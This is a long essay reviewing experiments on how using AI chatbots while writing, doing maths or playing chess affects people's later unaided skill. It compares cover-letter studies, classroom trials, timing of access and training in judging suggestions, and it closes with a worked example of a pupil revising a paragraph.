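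Better drafts could also make choosing worse practice. Fourie suggests that people may look less carefully when they monitor a system that is usually right than when they produce the answer themselves. They would also have fewer faults to learn from. If half of a chatbot's letters had a serious problem, the resident would see one often. If only one in fifty did, the resident might write to the council for years without seeing a serious problem, and would have had very little practice at spotting one when it came.

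## What writers can do once the AI is taken away

To test whether less practice at finding faults makes someone a worse writer, researchers can take the AI away and see how well the person writes without it. The results vary widely. In the largest writing experiments, people learned more from a few minutes with an AI tool than from practising alone. In a two-month study of university classes, the students who used AI most freely wrote the best essays while they had it and the weakest ones afterwards.

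### A few minutes of practice

Lira and colleagues ran three experiments with the tool that rewrote Taylor's cover letter. Everyone first spent two minutes improving a badly written letter, then had a short lesson on the five principles of professional writing. In the first experiment, with 2,238 adults, some people then rewrote a second letter with the tool, some rewrote it alone, and some skipped this step. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

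On average, people who had practised with AI scored 5.01 out of 10, people who had practised alone scored 4.53, and people who hadn't practised scored 4.41. Researchers often express a gap like this as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. Here the standard deviation was about 1.26 points, so the gap between practising with AI and practising alone was

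$$d = \frac{5.01 - 4.53}{1.26} \approx 0.38$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised with AI would beat about 65% of those who practised alone, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Most people came back the next day to rewrite another letter, and the gap was then 0.41.

People who practised alone did only slightly better than people who didn't practise, and the difference could be due to chance. This doesn't fit well with the view that people learn by drafting for themselves, especially since those who practised alone had also received an AI-written suggestion for improving their practice letter. They may have been tired or bored by the end, since they spent about 40 seconds less on the final letter than people who had skipped the practice. But people who had practised with AI also hurried, and they still did better.

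The second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. Everyone first rewrote a letter alone. Later, some improved it with the tool, some worked from an editor's comments and rewritten version, and some searched Google for examples and tips. When they all wrote a new letter without help, those who had used the tool scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group and 0.46 higher than the Google group.

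In the third experiment, with 2,003 people, one group could look at a letter the tool had already rewritten but couldn't edit it. They spent about three minutes less on this stage than people who practised alone, but scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the next letter. They also did as well as people who had used the tool themselves. So the tool seems to have helped mainly by showing people a good example, as defenders of AI help would expect.

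In the first experiment, learners who had practised with AI learned more than those who had practised alone, but the two groups gave similar ratings of their own skill and of how much they had learned. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

### What the cover-letter test measured

An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored each final letter on the five principles, and Lira and colleagues averaged the five scores. In the first experiment, the gain from practising with AI instead of alone was very uneven:

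| Principle | What earns a high score | Alone | With AI | Gain |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less is more | Few words, ideas and requests | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Easy reading | Short, common words and short sentences | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Easy navigation | Headings, and key information where readers will see it | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
| Formatting | Sparing use of bold, italics or underlining | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
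| Easy responding | Few steps for the reader to take | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |

Navigation and formatting account for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. One example could teach these skills, because someone who has just read a letter with headings and a short list can use both in the next one. This is useful, since employers skim. But none of the five principles covers whether a claim is true, definite or supported by evidence, so Taylor would have received no credit for naming an employer.

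Two people also scored 100 of the letters, and GPT-4o agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. But all three used the same five principles, so this shows only that the model applied those principles competently.

Lira and colleagues got closer to what an employer wants by showing other people pairs of letters and asking which applicant they would rather interview. In the first experiment, practising with AI gave a small but real advantage: letters by people who had done so won 54% of their pairings on average, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for people who hadn't practised. In the second experiment, letters by people who had used the tool and letters by people who had worked with an editor both won 51%. The tool's lead over the editors therefore disappeared when judges chose whom to interview instead of scoring the principles the tool was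 built to apply.

The test covers a little editorial judgement, because rewriting a bad letter requires finding what is wrong with it. But the lesson had just told everyone which faults to look for, and nobody had to decide what the letter should be about. Many participants also weren't beginners. In the first experiment, their average age was 36 and more than three-quarters had a degree, although weaker writers seem to have gained about as much as stronger ones.

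### Eight weeks of essays

Chen (2026), in *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, studied a setting closer to an ordinary writing course. Six classes of Chinese undergraduates were learning to write academic essays in English, and 168 students completed the study. Two classes wrote without AI. Two had "open" use of ChatGPT and could ask it for anything, as long as they kept a record.

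The other two classes had "bounded" use. These students could ask ChatGPT for questions to think about, alternative outlines, weaknesses in a draft, or help with wording. They couldn't ask for whole paragraphs, a final thesis, a ready-made counterargument or a full rewrite. They also had to record whether they accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion, and why.

In the eighth week, everyone wrote an essay on a new topic in a supervised room, without AI, notes or a dictionary. They had 35 minutes to write a draft and 25 to revise it. Raters who didn't know which class a student was in gave scores from 1 to 5:

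| | No AI | Bounded use | Open use |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing quality before the course | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Writing quality during the course, with any AI allowed | 3.57 | 3.83 | 4.02 |
| Writing quality in week 8, without AI | 3.66 | 3.88 | 3.59 |
| Depth of argument in week 8 | 3.57 | 3.86 | 3.40 |
| Quality of revision in week 8 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 3.46 |

A teacher who saw only the coursework would have concluded that open use worked best. As with the beginners in Fourie's model, testing the open-use students before and after the course would not have revealed any loss, because their unaided writing had improved from 3.20 to 3.59.

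The results for the classes without AI fit neither of the simpler views. These classes did slightly better than the open classes in writing quality and had a larger lead in argument and revision, as people who think writers must draft for themselves would expect. But they did worse than the bounded classes on every measure, when they should have come first if drafting without help were the best way to learn.

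Of all the measures in these studies, the revision score comes closest to capturing editorial judgement, because the raters could compare each student's draft with the final version. But the students were revising their own essays on a topic they had just spent 35 minutes thinking about, and didn't have to find the faults in a stranger's text.

### Why six classes are so few

Chen assigned whole classes, not individual students, to the three conditions, so the study provides weaker evidence than its 168 students might suggest. Students in a class share a timetable and influence each other, so a lively class can raise 28 scores at once. Two instructors each taught one class in every condition, so no group had the better teacher, but differences between the classes themselves could still have affected the results.

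Consider only the four classes that used ChatGPT, and suppose that the limits made no difference. The number of ways to choose which two classes get the limits is

$$\binom{4}{2} = 6$$

In one of those six, the two strongest classes would both get the limits, so both bounded classes could beat both open ones by luck alone one time in six. Chen used a more elaborate method that allows for students' earlier scores, and found that chance would produce gaps as large as those in week 8 about 5% to 6% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. Chen calls the results a classroom pattern and does not claim to have proved that the limits caused them.

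Even if the gap is real, it may come from having to justify decisions about AI suggestions rather than from the limits. Only the bounded classes had to do this, and it may have taught them to revise. It could also explain their lead over the classes without AI, which didn't have to justify any changes. A fourth group that wrote without AI but explained every revision would have helped settle this.

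Students in the open classes also wrote less. They spent about 40 minutes drafting each assignment, compared with 48 in the bounded classes, and wrote about 56% of their final text themselves, compared with 78%.

### Four layers of offloading

Chen also examined what the students handed over, by reading their requests to ChatGPT and comparing its answers with their drafts. The study divides offloading into four layers. Coders scored each from 1, meaning that the student did the work, to 5, meaning that ChatGPT did most of it and the student changed little:

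| Layer | What it covers | In the bus letter | Bounded use | Open use |
|:---|:---|:---|---:|---:|
| Surface | Grammar, vocabulary and phrasing | Correcting "shud" | 3.68 | 4.10 |
| Structural | Outlines and order | Moving the request to the first line | 3.05 | 3.92 |
| Idea | Claims, examples and points of view | Suggesting the hospital shift as an example | 2.91 | 3.88 |
| Reasoning | Links between evidence and claims, and answers to objections | Explaining why a late shift justifies a later bus | 2.73 | 3.79 |

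Both groups handed a lot of surface work to the AI, and the gap between them widened with each layer. Chen then estimated how far each layer could account for the open classes' lower week 8 scores for *higher-order thinking*, which combines argument, evidence, evaluation and revision. The bounded classes led by 0.34 points after adjustment for students' starting levels. Offloading reasoning could account for all of that lead, while offloading surface work could account for only about a quarter of it.

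Fourie would predict this result, since he considers settled wording fairly safe to hand over and the first statement of a problem much less so. The study is also the only one here that measures those tasks separately in people learning to write. But the students chose what to hand over, and those who handed over their reasoning tended to hand over the other layers too. Struggling or being bored may lead a student both to ask ChatGPT for the argument and to write a weak essay in week 8.

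### Brain activity and remembered sentences

The best-known study of writing with AI provides less evidence about skill than its reputation suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, which only 18 people attended, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

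The ChatGPT group generally had weaker connections between brain regions while they wrote, felt less ownership of their essays, and had more trouble quoting a sentence from them. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as "cognitive debt", meaning that saving mental effort now reduces learning later.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also found contradictions in the original paper. In one place, people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, and in another the reverse is true. The fourth session reused topics that people had already written about, so practice could have affected the results. Weaker connections may reflect differences in attention or lower motivation rather than less learning.

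The memory result is more believable, at least for the first three sessions. People remember words better when they produce them, as the experiments with "winter" and "snow" showed, so they probably remember ChatGPT's sentences less well than their own. Stanković and colleagues note that the search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group with no tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates a debt.

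Someone who forgets a sentence may still be able to write a good one. A resident who can't quote the letter about the 14 bus, for example, may still know exactly why the bus should run until midnight. Lira and colleagues point out that Kosmyna and colleagues never tested the three groups' writing skill without AI.

### Unaided answers about work done with AI

Researchers have also tested whether people still understand a subject after writing about it with AI. Besides comparing different kinds of ChatGPT user, as described earlier, Contractor and Reyes compared everyone who was allowed AI with everyone who wasn't. This comparison is fairer because the researchers decided at random who could use AI. All 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read and write in the first session.

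A week later, when nobody had AI, the students who had previously been allowed to use it wrote essays that scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those of students who hadn't. A gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is promising but not firm. The clearest gains were in the use of evidence (0.35) and in style and clarity (0.27).

The students wrote more clearly in the second essay even though access to AI had moved about five percentage points of their time from writing to reading and searching. This may be because they understood the subject better. If so, AI can help people have something to say, but both essays were on the same topic, so we don't know whether the students would write better about anything else.

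*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a test that would suit the resident. Adults answered a work email about a problem, some with an AI assistant. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem to an imagined boss who hadn't read the reply. Someone who had sent a good email without understanding it would struggle to answer. According to Contractor and Reyes, adults with less education who had used AI kept some of their advantage in this part of the test. Some of them had evidently learned something about the problem from the assistant, though they answered straight after writing the email.

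A trial with law students had a similar result. Students who used AI to draw together legal materials did better when they later had to apply the rules alone, apparently because they understood the rules better. The researcher, Daniel Schwarcz, had expected them to struggle. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, he adds that stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise.

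### Mathematics, logic puzzles and chess

The most widely cited evidence of harm comes from Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkish high schools. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. Contractor and Reyes put that loss at 0.19 standard deviations, half the gain that Lira and colleagues found for cover letters.

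The tutor that gave only hints avoided most of this harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) stresses that this isn't evidence that the tutor taught pupils more than ordinary practice would have.

The pupils misjudged how much both versions of the chatbot had helped them. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, those with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with the hints thought they had done significantly better. The adults who practised cover letters did not make this mistake, so people's awareness of what they have learned may depend on the task.

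In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues gave 124 adults puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. People worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that always gave the correct position of one object, chosen at random. A correct puzzle earned one point, and each use of the button deducted 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 for another.

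Once the help was taken away, all three groups were equally accurate. But the group that had cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no help and 87 for the group that had more expensive help. Nearly doubling the price was apparently enough to prevent the slowdown.

Wu and colleagues also combined speed and accuracy into one score. The group with cheap help improved least on this score, but even when testing only for harm, chance could produce a gap this large between it and the group without AI about one time in ten. More suggestively, people improved more if they worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for this effort, the number of times people asked made no clear difference. However, people who persist with a puzzle may also learn fastest.

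The effect was larger in chess. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 students from chess clubs. Software gave all of them automatic tips at important moments. Half also had a button they could press at any time. According to *Research platform overview*, it revealed the move to play. Players with the button improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%.

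The button did the most harm when players used it on problems that were hard but within their reach. It made little difference on very easy or impossibly difficult problems. Players pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. Keener players were harmed less, but more skilled players were harmed no less than beginners.

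They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made winning feel like less of an achievement. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing less would have cut it from 64% to about 49%. That drop is less than half the gap, so the rest presumably came from learning less in each game.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning, and found that AI raised test scores by about 0.19 standard deviations on average. But that average covers studies of cover letters, equations and computer programs, so it is of little use to someone deciding how to learn to write, and the differences between the studies are more informative.

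Finished work shows only some of the skills that produced it. A reader can see the headings in a good cover letter and copy them, but a correct answer to an equation doesn't show how anyone found it, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge when they warn that their result may not extend to mathematics. Writing also involves skills that readers can't see. The finished bus letter shows that the request belongs in the first line, but not how the resident worked out that the real complaint was about the hospital shift, or which weaker complaints they rejected. One good example should therefore teach layout much more easily than it teaches what to say, and the cover-letter experiments tested mostly layout.

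The results also depend on who grades the essays. In an early draft of their paper, Contractor and Reyes used graders from the general public and found no clear difference between essays written with and without AI. They then recruited graders with a master's degree or doctorate and averaged their scores with an AI grader's. By this measure, the essays written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher. These essays came from the first session, but scores for unaided work depend on the graders in the same way.

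Taking the tool away can also lower people's scores for reasons other than skill. In a small study, Song and colleagues found that Korean students felt anxious and uncertain when they had less AI help than before. Someone who has written with a chatbot for a year may do badly in the first hour without it and recover by the end of the week. None of the experiments here gave people time to get used to working alone before testing them.

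Whether AI help looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. Practising a cover letter alone taught people almost nothing, so AI only had to teach them something to do better. It might have done worse than a month with a good teacher. In the chess experiment, both groups trained with AI. The result is evidence against a button that reveals the answer, but it can't show whether the automatic tips were better than no AI. Chen's open classes did better than in their own earlier essays, slightly worse than the classes without AI, and clearly worse than the bounded classes.

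Most of the encouraging results come from short studies. Lira and colleagues' participants used AI once, for about four minutes, and took their last test a day later. For *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui had students learn about AI with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less, according to Dolan's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (2026). Contractor and Reyes found the opposite after a week, so time alone doesn't explain the different results, but a week may be too short to see what people forget.

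How many times people use AI may matter more than how long they wait before being tested. If practice improves judgement a little at a time, as in Fourie's model, one session can hardly reveal what someone loses by missing most of that practice. A short study also can't capture a habit that grows over time, as the chess players' did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people were more accurate while using AI, but their accuracy on new items just afterwards fell from week to week.

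The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes effects over a much longer period. Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam marks had fallen by 20%. Their entrance exam results fell by a similar amount, but the full drop took about two years to appear. The researchers compared these students with others who hadn't started yet, and relied on the students to say when they had begun. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so some may have started because they were already falling behind.

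The last difference is the kind of help people got. In mathematics and chess, people learned less when they could get the answer on demand, and students in Chen's classes did best when ChatGPT could criticise their writing but not write for them. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people who had asked AI for hints later did 0.29 standard deviations better on their own than people who had asked for answers. This fits Lan and Niu's expectation that people learn more when AI helps with part of a task than when it does all of it.

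The cover-letter results seem to contradict all of this, because the tool supplied a complete rewrite and people learned even when they only looked at it. They may have learned because of the lesson beforehand, which taught five principles with an example of each. They could then see how each principle applied in the rewritten letter, much like studying a worked example. A resident who pastes in a letter and types "make this better" gets the same kind of rewrite without the principles. Lira and colleagues gave everyone the lesson, so we can't tell from their experiments how much people would have learned from the rewrite alone.

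## Can training and the order of work protect learning?

If the rewritten cover letters were instructive because of a short lesson, a chatbot that harms one student's learning might help another who has had some training or who uses it later in the writing process. The conditional view has little practical use unless something like this is true, because a beginner who understands Fourie's distinction between wording a problem and first stating it can still ask for a finished draft.

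### Two kinds of training

In *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, Dai (2026) tested two kinds of training on 120 Chinese undergraduates studying English. Over six weeks, each student wrote four argumentative essays of 800 to 1,000 words. They wrote and revised the first and last without AI. For the second and third, Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 15 to 20 suggestions on each draft, and they had two days to revise it.

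Dai randomly assigned the students to four groups of 30, balanced for ability. One group received the suggestions without training. Another spent 15 to 25 minutes learning a routine for handling them: identify the kind of problem, judge whether the suggestion is valid and relevant, make the change, and check that it worked. These students also recorded what they did with each suggestion and why.

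The third group practised judging their own work. They read sample essays of different quality, predicted their own mark out of 100, compared it with the teachers' mark, and noted whether they tended to guess too high or too low. This took 10 to 15 minutes per essay. The fourth group had both kinds of training.

| Training | Average gain from first to final draft | Average error in predicting own mark | Predictions more than 5 points too high |
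|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.10 | 4.17 | 23.3% |
| Handling suggestions | 6.10 | 4.40 | 32.5% |
| Predicting marks | 4.56 | 2.25 | 5.0% |
| Both | 7.92 | 4.57 | 30.0% |

The gains are averages for the last three essays. Students who learned to handle suggestions improved their drafts about twice as much as untrained students. How large an effect this is depends on what you divide by. Students' gains varied by only about 2 points, but their marks on the very first draft varied by about 7.7:

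$$\frac{6.10-3.10}{2.00} \approx 1.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{6.10-3.10}{7.69} \approx 0.39$$

The first figure would be enormous for an educational experiment. The second is fairer to compare with the cover-letter results, which also used the spread of scores. It is about the same size as the benefit of practising with AI in the cover-letter study. By the second measure, practice at predicting marks improved the drafts by 0.18 standard deviations, and the two kinds of training together by 0.57.

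Practice at predicting marks seems to have improved self-assessment more than it improved writing. The group that practised had a prediction error 1.92 points smaller, or about 0.73 standard deviations. But this group was already more accurate on the first essay, and the table seems to include that essay, since 32.5% of all 120 essays is a whole number (39) and 32.5% of the later 90 is not. Dai still found the clearest benefit in this group after adjusting for the initial difference, but doesn't report the size of the adjusted effect.

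The students who had both kinds of training are a bigger problem for this finding, because they also practised predicting their marks yet predicted them no better than untrained students. Dai suggests that the two kinds of training may have divided their attention. With 30 students in a group, the result could also be due to chance.

The groups ranked in the same order on the last essay, done without AI, and most gains were only slightly smaller than before. This is encouraging because the students had to find the faults themselves. However, every group had used AI earlier, so the experiment can't show whether any of them learned more than they would have without it. Dai also reports that trained students made more changes to structure and argument, but the figures conflict. For students with both kinds of training, such changes make up 48% of revisions in one part of the paper and 55% in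 another.

If the split between the two kinds of training is real, improving a text and knowing how good it is are partly separate abilities. This seems plausible, since you can see that a new paragraph is better than the old one without knowing whether a teacher would give the essay 70 or 80. Editorial judgement depends on the first ability for choosing between changes, and the second, calibration, helps a writer decide when to stop. A writer who is only well calibrated may be stuck like Sommers's students, who knew something larger was wrong but not how to fix it.

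### Having to give a reason

Dai's routine and Chen's bounded classes both required a written reason for each decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this step separately in *Think Before You Accept*. Students on an American data science course drafted a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions. The researchers had arranged for four to be bad. One cited invented research, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one put the main hypothesis after a long background section.

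Sixty-five students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 also had to explain each decision. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the bad suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, so giving reasons didn't make them suspicious of everything.

Many of the reasons students gave were thin. One student accepted the invented research because "extra evidence always nice", and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every bad suggestion. The requirement may have worked partly by slowing students down. Excluding students who accepted everything, those who gave reasons typically took about five minutes over the eight decisions, compared with two minutes for those who didn't. Tao and colleagues didn't test whether students stayed as careful once they no longer had to give reasons.

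### Writing first or asking first

Experiments on generating ideas give some support to Fourie's advice to write your own account before asking for prose. In *Timing Matters*, 60 people listed arguments for a given claim. Half could use a language model from the start, and the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first. People who started with the model ended up with ideas that shared more of its vocabulary. The experiment's design partly explains this difference, because the others already had at least three ideas when they first saw the model's.

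In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran a larger trial with 393 people. Participants played a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They were given seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a chatbot available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

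Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented facts, repeated arguments and writing errors. The scores therefore depend much more on substance than on polish:

| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|:---|---:|---:|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
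| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Asking the chatbot first worked better under time pressure, but working alone first looked better when people had time to think. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, but it could explain the gap between any two of the 30-minute groups. People who had the chatbot for the first 10 of their 30 minutes had the same 20 minutes alone as people who got it at the end. Yet they added hardly any more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than people who had only 10 minutes in total. This fits Fourie's suspicion that a first draft is hard to leave behind.

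Late help also had an advantage over no help. Among people given 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays. Eight of the 48 people with late access had argued only against the company's offer before using the chatbot, and then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. But Zhi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write a later essay without AI, so their evidence about which order produces a good essay doesn't show which order helps people learn to write one.

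Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, did include a test without AI, though of reading rather than writing. A program controlled when some students could open a chatbot, often only after they had given wrong answers. On the eight-question final test, these students averaged 5.1, compared with 4.0 for students who had always had the chatbot and 5.3 for those who had never had it. The students with controlled access were also better than those with constant access at telling which of their answers were right.

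However, the controlled group made far fewer chatbot requests, about 2.5 per student compared with 11, and 43 per cent of the group never used it. The group's better scores may therefore have come from having less help rather than from having it at the right moment. Some students also found that they could unlock the chatbot by answering wrongly on purpose.

There is even less evidence for limiting the amount of help. In a pilot by Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, 24 students wrote an essay with no chatbot, with three short chatbot answers, or with unlimited chatbot use. The essays were about equally good. Five of the eight students with limited use would have submitted theirs as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited use. Most of that difference could have disappeared if two students had answered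 differently.

The law students discussed on the American Arbitration Association's podcast are a counterexample to the idea that students should write before using AI, because they did better alone after using it early. Some students interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* worked in a similar way. Those who most wanted to learn used AI heavily at the start to explore a subject, then gradually stopped as they wrote, while those who cared most about the quality of the result did roughly the opposite. The learners still worked out the argument and interpretation themselves, so their early use of AI was quite different from asking a chatbot what to argue.

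### Why the best order may depend on expertise

Worked examples help beginners most, but this advantage shrinks as people learn more and can reverse. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the *expertise reversal effect* in 2003. It suggests that beginners should see an example first, while experienced writers should start with their own draft.

Manu Kapur's work on *productive failure*, which began to appear in 2008, suggests that learners should attempt a problem before being taught the method. According to Rotter and colleagues, they often fail, but the attempt makes them recall what they already know and notice its limits, so they get more from the explanation that follows. The benefit depends on the struggle staying manageable, because people who are overwhelmed give up.

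Both can be right if what matters is whether the learner knows enough to make a useful attempt. The resident knows the 14 bus well but has never written to a council. They can probably draft a rough complaint about the bus, and a chatbot that supplies one first may keep them from writing their own. But they can't work out the conventions of a formal letter by struggling, so it makes sense to show them a good letter about something else, such as a broken street light. A student writing about a subject they have never studied may need an explanation of it before attempting anything. No experiment has tested this division of the work with beginners, but it would explain why the law students could benefit from asking early.

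### Tools that question the writer

Some researchers have built tools that keep the chatbot from supplying the text. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes one that gives no feedback while the person is writing. When the writer asks for an analysis, a language model maps the claims and the reasons for them, then checks whether each reason supports its claim. In one version, a chatbot asks about the weak links one at a time, for example "how does Y actually support X?" It adds a reminder to the draft only after the writer has put the problem into words.

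This leaves the writer to diagnose the fault, whereas asking the tool to "make this better" does not. But the tool can be wrong. In a test on 100 pairs of short statements, the model correctly judged whether one followed from the other 87% of the time. If it did as well on essays, it would misjudge about 1.3 links on average in an essay with ten, and a beginner might spend time repairing a sound argument. The tool also doesn't check whether the evidence is true, so a false claim could pass. The letter about the "vital role" of public transport might pass as well, since it contains hardly any argument.

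Only seven people tried the tool, four of them with the questioning chatbot. One liked that it "let me think for myself", and another said it had asked a question that the next sentences answered. Hugenroth and colleagues didn't test whether anyone wrote better afterwards.

Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, modelled a similar tool, Writor, on university writing centres, where tutors discuss students' drafts with them. American centres began in the 1940s largely to clean up students' papers, and decades later shifted towards helping students become better writers. Writor helps writers set goals and gives feedback on their drafts, but doesn't give them text to copy. Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and thought its feedback was at least as good as an ordinary chatbot's. The teachers who were most sceptical of AI liked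 it best, but no students took part in the review.

Giving the AI a more active role may not be enough to protect learning. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) compared an agent that waited for students to ask with one that took the initiative. When students wrote without the AI immediately afterwards, their performance did not clearly differ by which agent they had used. Students who understood generative AI better did slightly better.

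### A course that required a draft first

*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027) studied three years of a first-year computing course in which students wrote two short essays on ethics. The researchers collected 1,894 survey responses from 2024 to 2026. In the first two years, students could use AI if they disclosed it, and about two-thirds did.

In 2026 the teachers required every student to write a complete draft alone, covering at least two affected groups and a counterargument. Students could then ask an AI tool to refine it but not rewrite it. The instructions were to accept changes that made the essay clearer, reject any that changed the argument, and write a short reflection on the differences between the draft and the final essay. Use of AI rose to 93%, but the share of AI users who brainstormed with it on the first essay fell from 47%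 to 15%.

In both 2025 and 2026, using AI didn't predict students' marks on the second essay once the researchers accounted for their marks on the first. In 2026, users averaged 14.8 out of 16 and non-users 14.5. A difference would have been hard to detect, because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum in 2026, and two of the seven points in 2025 were for disclosing AI use and keeping to the required length. The marks also measured assisted work, and no later essay tested what the students could do without AI.

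The better evidence concerns how students behaved. More than 80% of AI users in 2026 said they had rejected or changed some suggestions, most often to protect their own ideas or meaning. One wrote of a chatbot's advice, "It told me one of my sources was wrong. It wasn't." Markers could compare the draft with the final essay, and they thought the reasoning had really developed in 85% of the first essays and 81% of the second. But the reflection counted for a quarter of the marks, so students had a good reason to describe themselves as careful. Both essays in 2026 followed the new rules, so Shakil and colleagues had no comparison group working without the rules.

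### One paragraph in four steps

These studies suggest a sequence for a beginner who wants to learn: make a claim, answer questions about it, revise alone, and get help with language last. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Here is how it might work for an invented pupil, Maya, who has to write about group projects at school and begins with this:

> Group projects are an important part of school life. They have many benefits, but they can sometimes be unfair, so teachers should think carefully about how they use them.

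Before opening a chatbot, Maya has to decide what she objects to. She remembers her last history project and writes, "Its unfair that everyone in the group gets the same mark." The sentence has a mistake in it, but unlike the original, it makes a claim somebody could disagree with. If she can't come up with a claim, she could read a good paragraph on another subject to see what one looks like without borrowing it.

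Maya asks the chatbot for three questions about her claim and tells it not to suggest arguments or wording. It asks why giving everyone the same mark is unfair when the group hands in one piece of work, how a teacher could know who did what, and whether group projects prepare people for jobs. Maya has to decide which questions matter. She drops the one about jobs because it would take her back to the general benefits of group work. She can't answer the one about the teacher, and realises that she has a complaint but no solution.

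**Her own revision.** She closes the chatbot and writes:

> In our last history project two of us wrote the whole report and all four of us got a B. Half the mark should be for a page that each person writes alone in class, so the teacher can see whose done the work.

Maya now has to check whether her solution answers the question. It doesn't quite, because a page written in class shows who knows the subject, and someone who worked hard might still write a bad one. She could change the solution or what she wants the mark to reward. She decides that knowing the subject matters more than hard work, and changes the ending to "so the teacher can see whose learned something". A chatbot could have pointed out the mismatch, but she would have had less practice at finding it herself.

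Maya leaves language help until last. She asks the chatbot to correct only spelling and grammar, and to list every change. It corrects "whose" to "who's", but it also replaces "a page that each person writes alone in class" with the more formal "an individual written component". For each change, Maya has to decide whether the sentence still makes the same claim and give a reason that refers to her own paragraph, not just say that it sounds better. She accepts the spelling correction but rejects the new phrase, because pupils could write an "individual written component" at home with someone else's help.

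Asking for a list of small corrections may also be easier on her confidence. In the pilot by Song and colleagues, five students lost confidence after AI help with sentences, and most of them had pasted in a complete draft for the chatbot to revise. Five students are too few to establish much, but it is harder to learn from a whole page rewritten in better prose than from a single corrected word.

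The sequence takes longer than asking the chatbot for a paragraph, and it suits homework better than an urgent email. If Maya had only ten minutes before the deadline, she might well get a better mark by asking the chatbot first.
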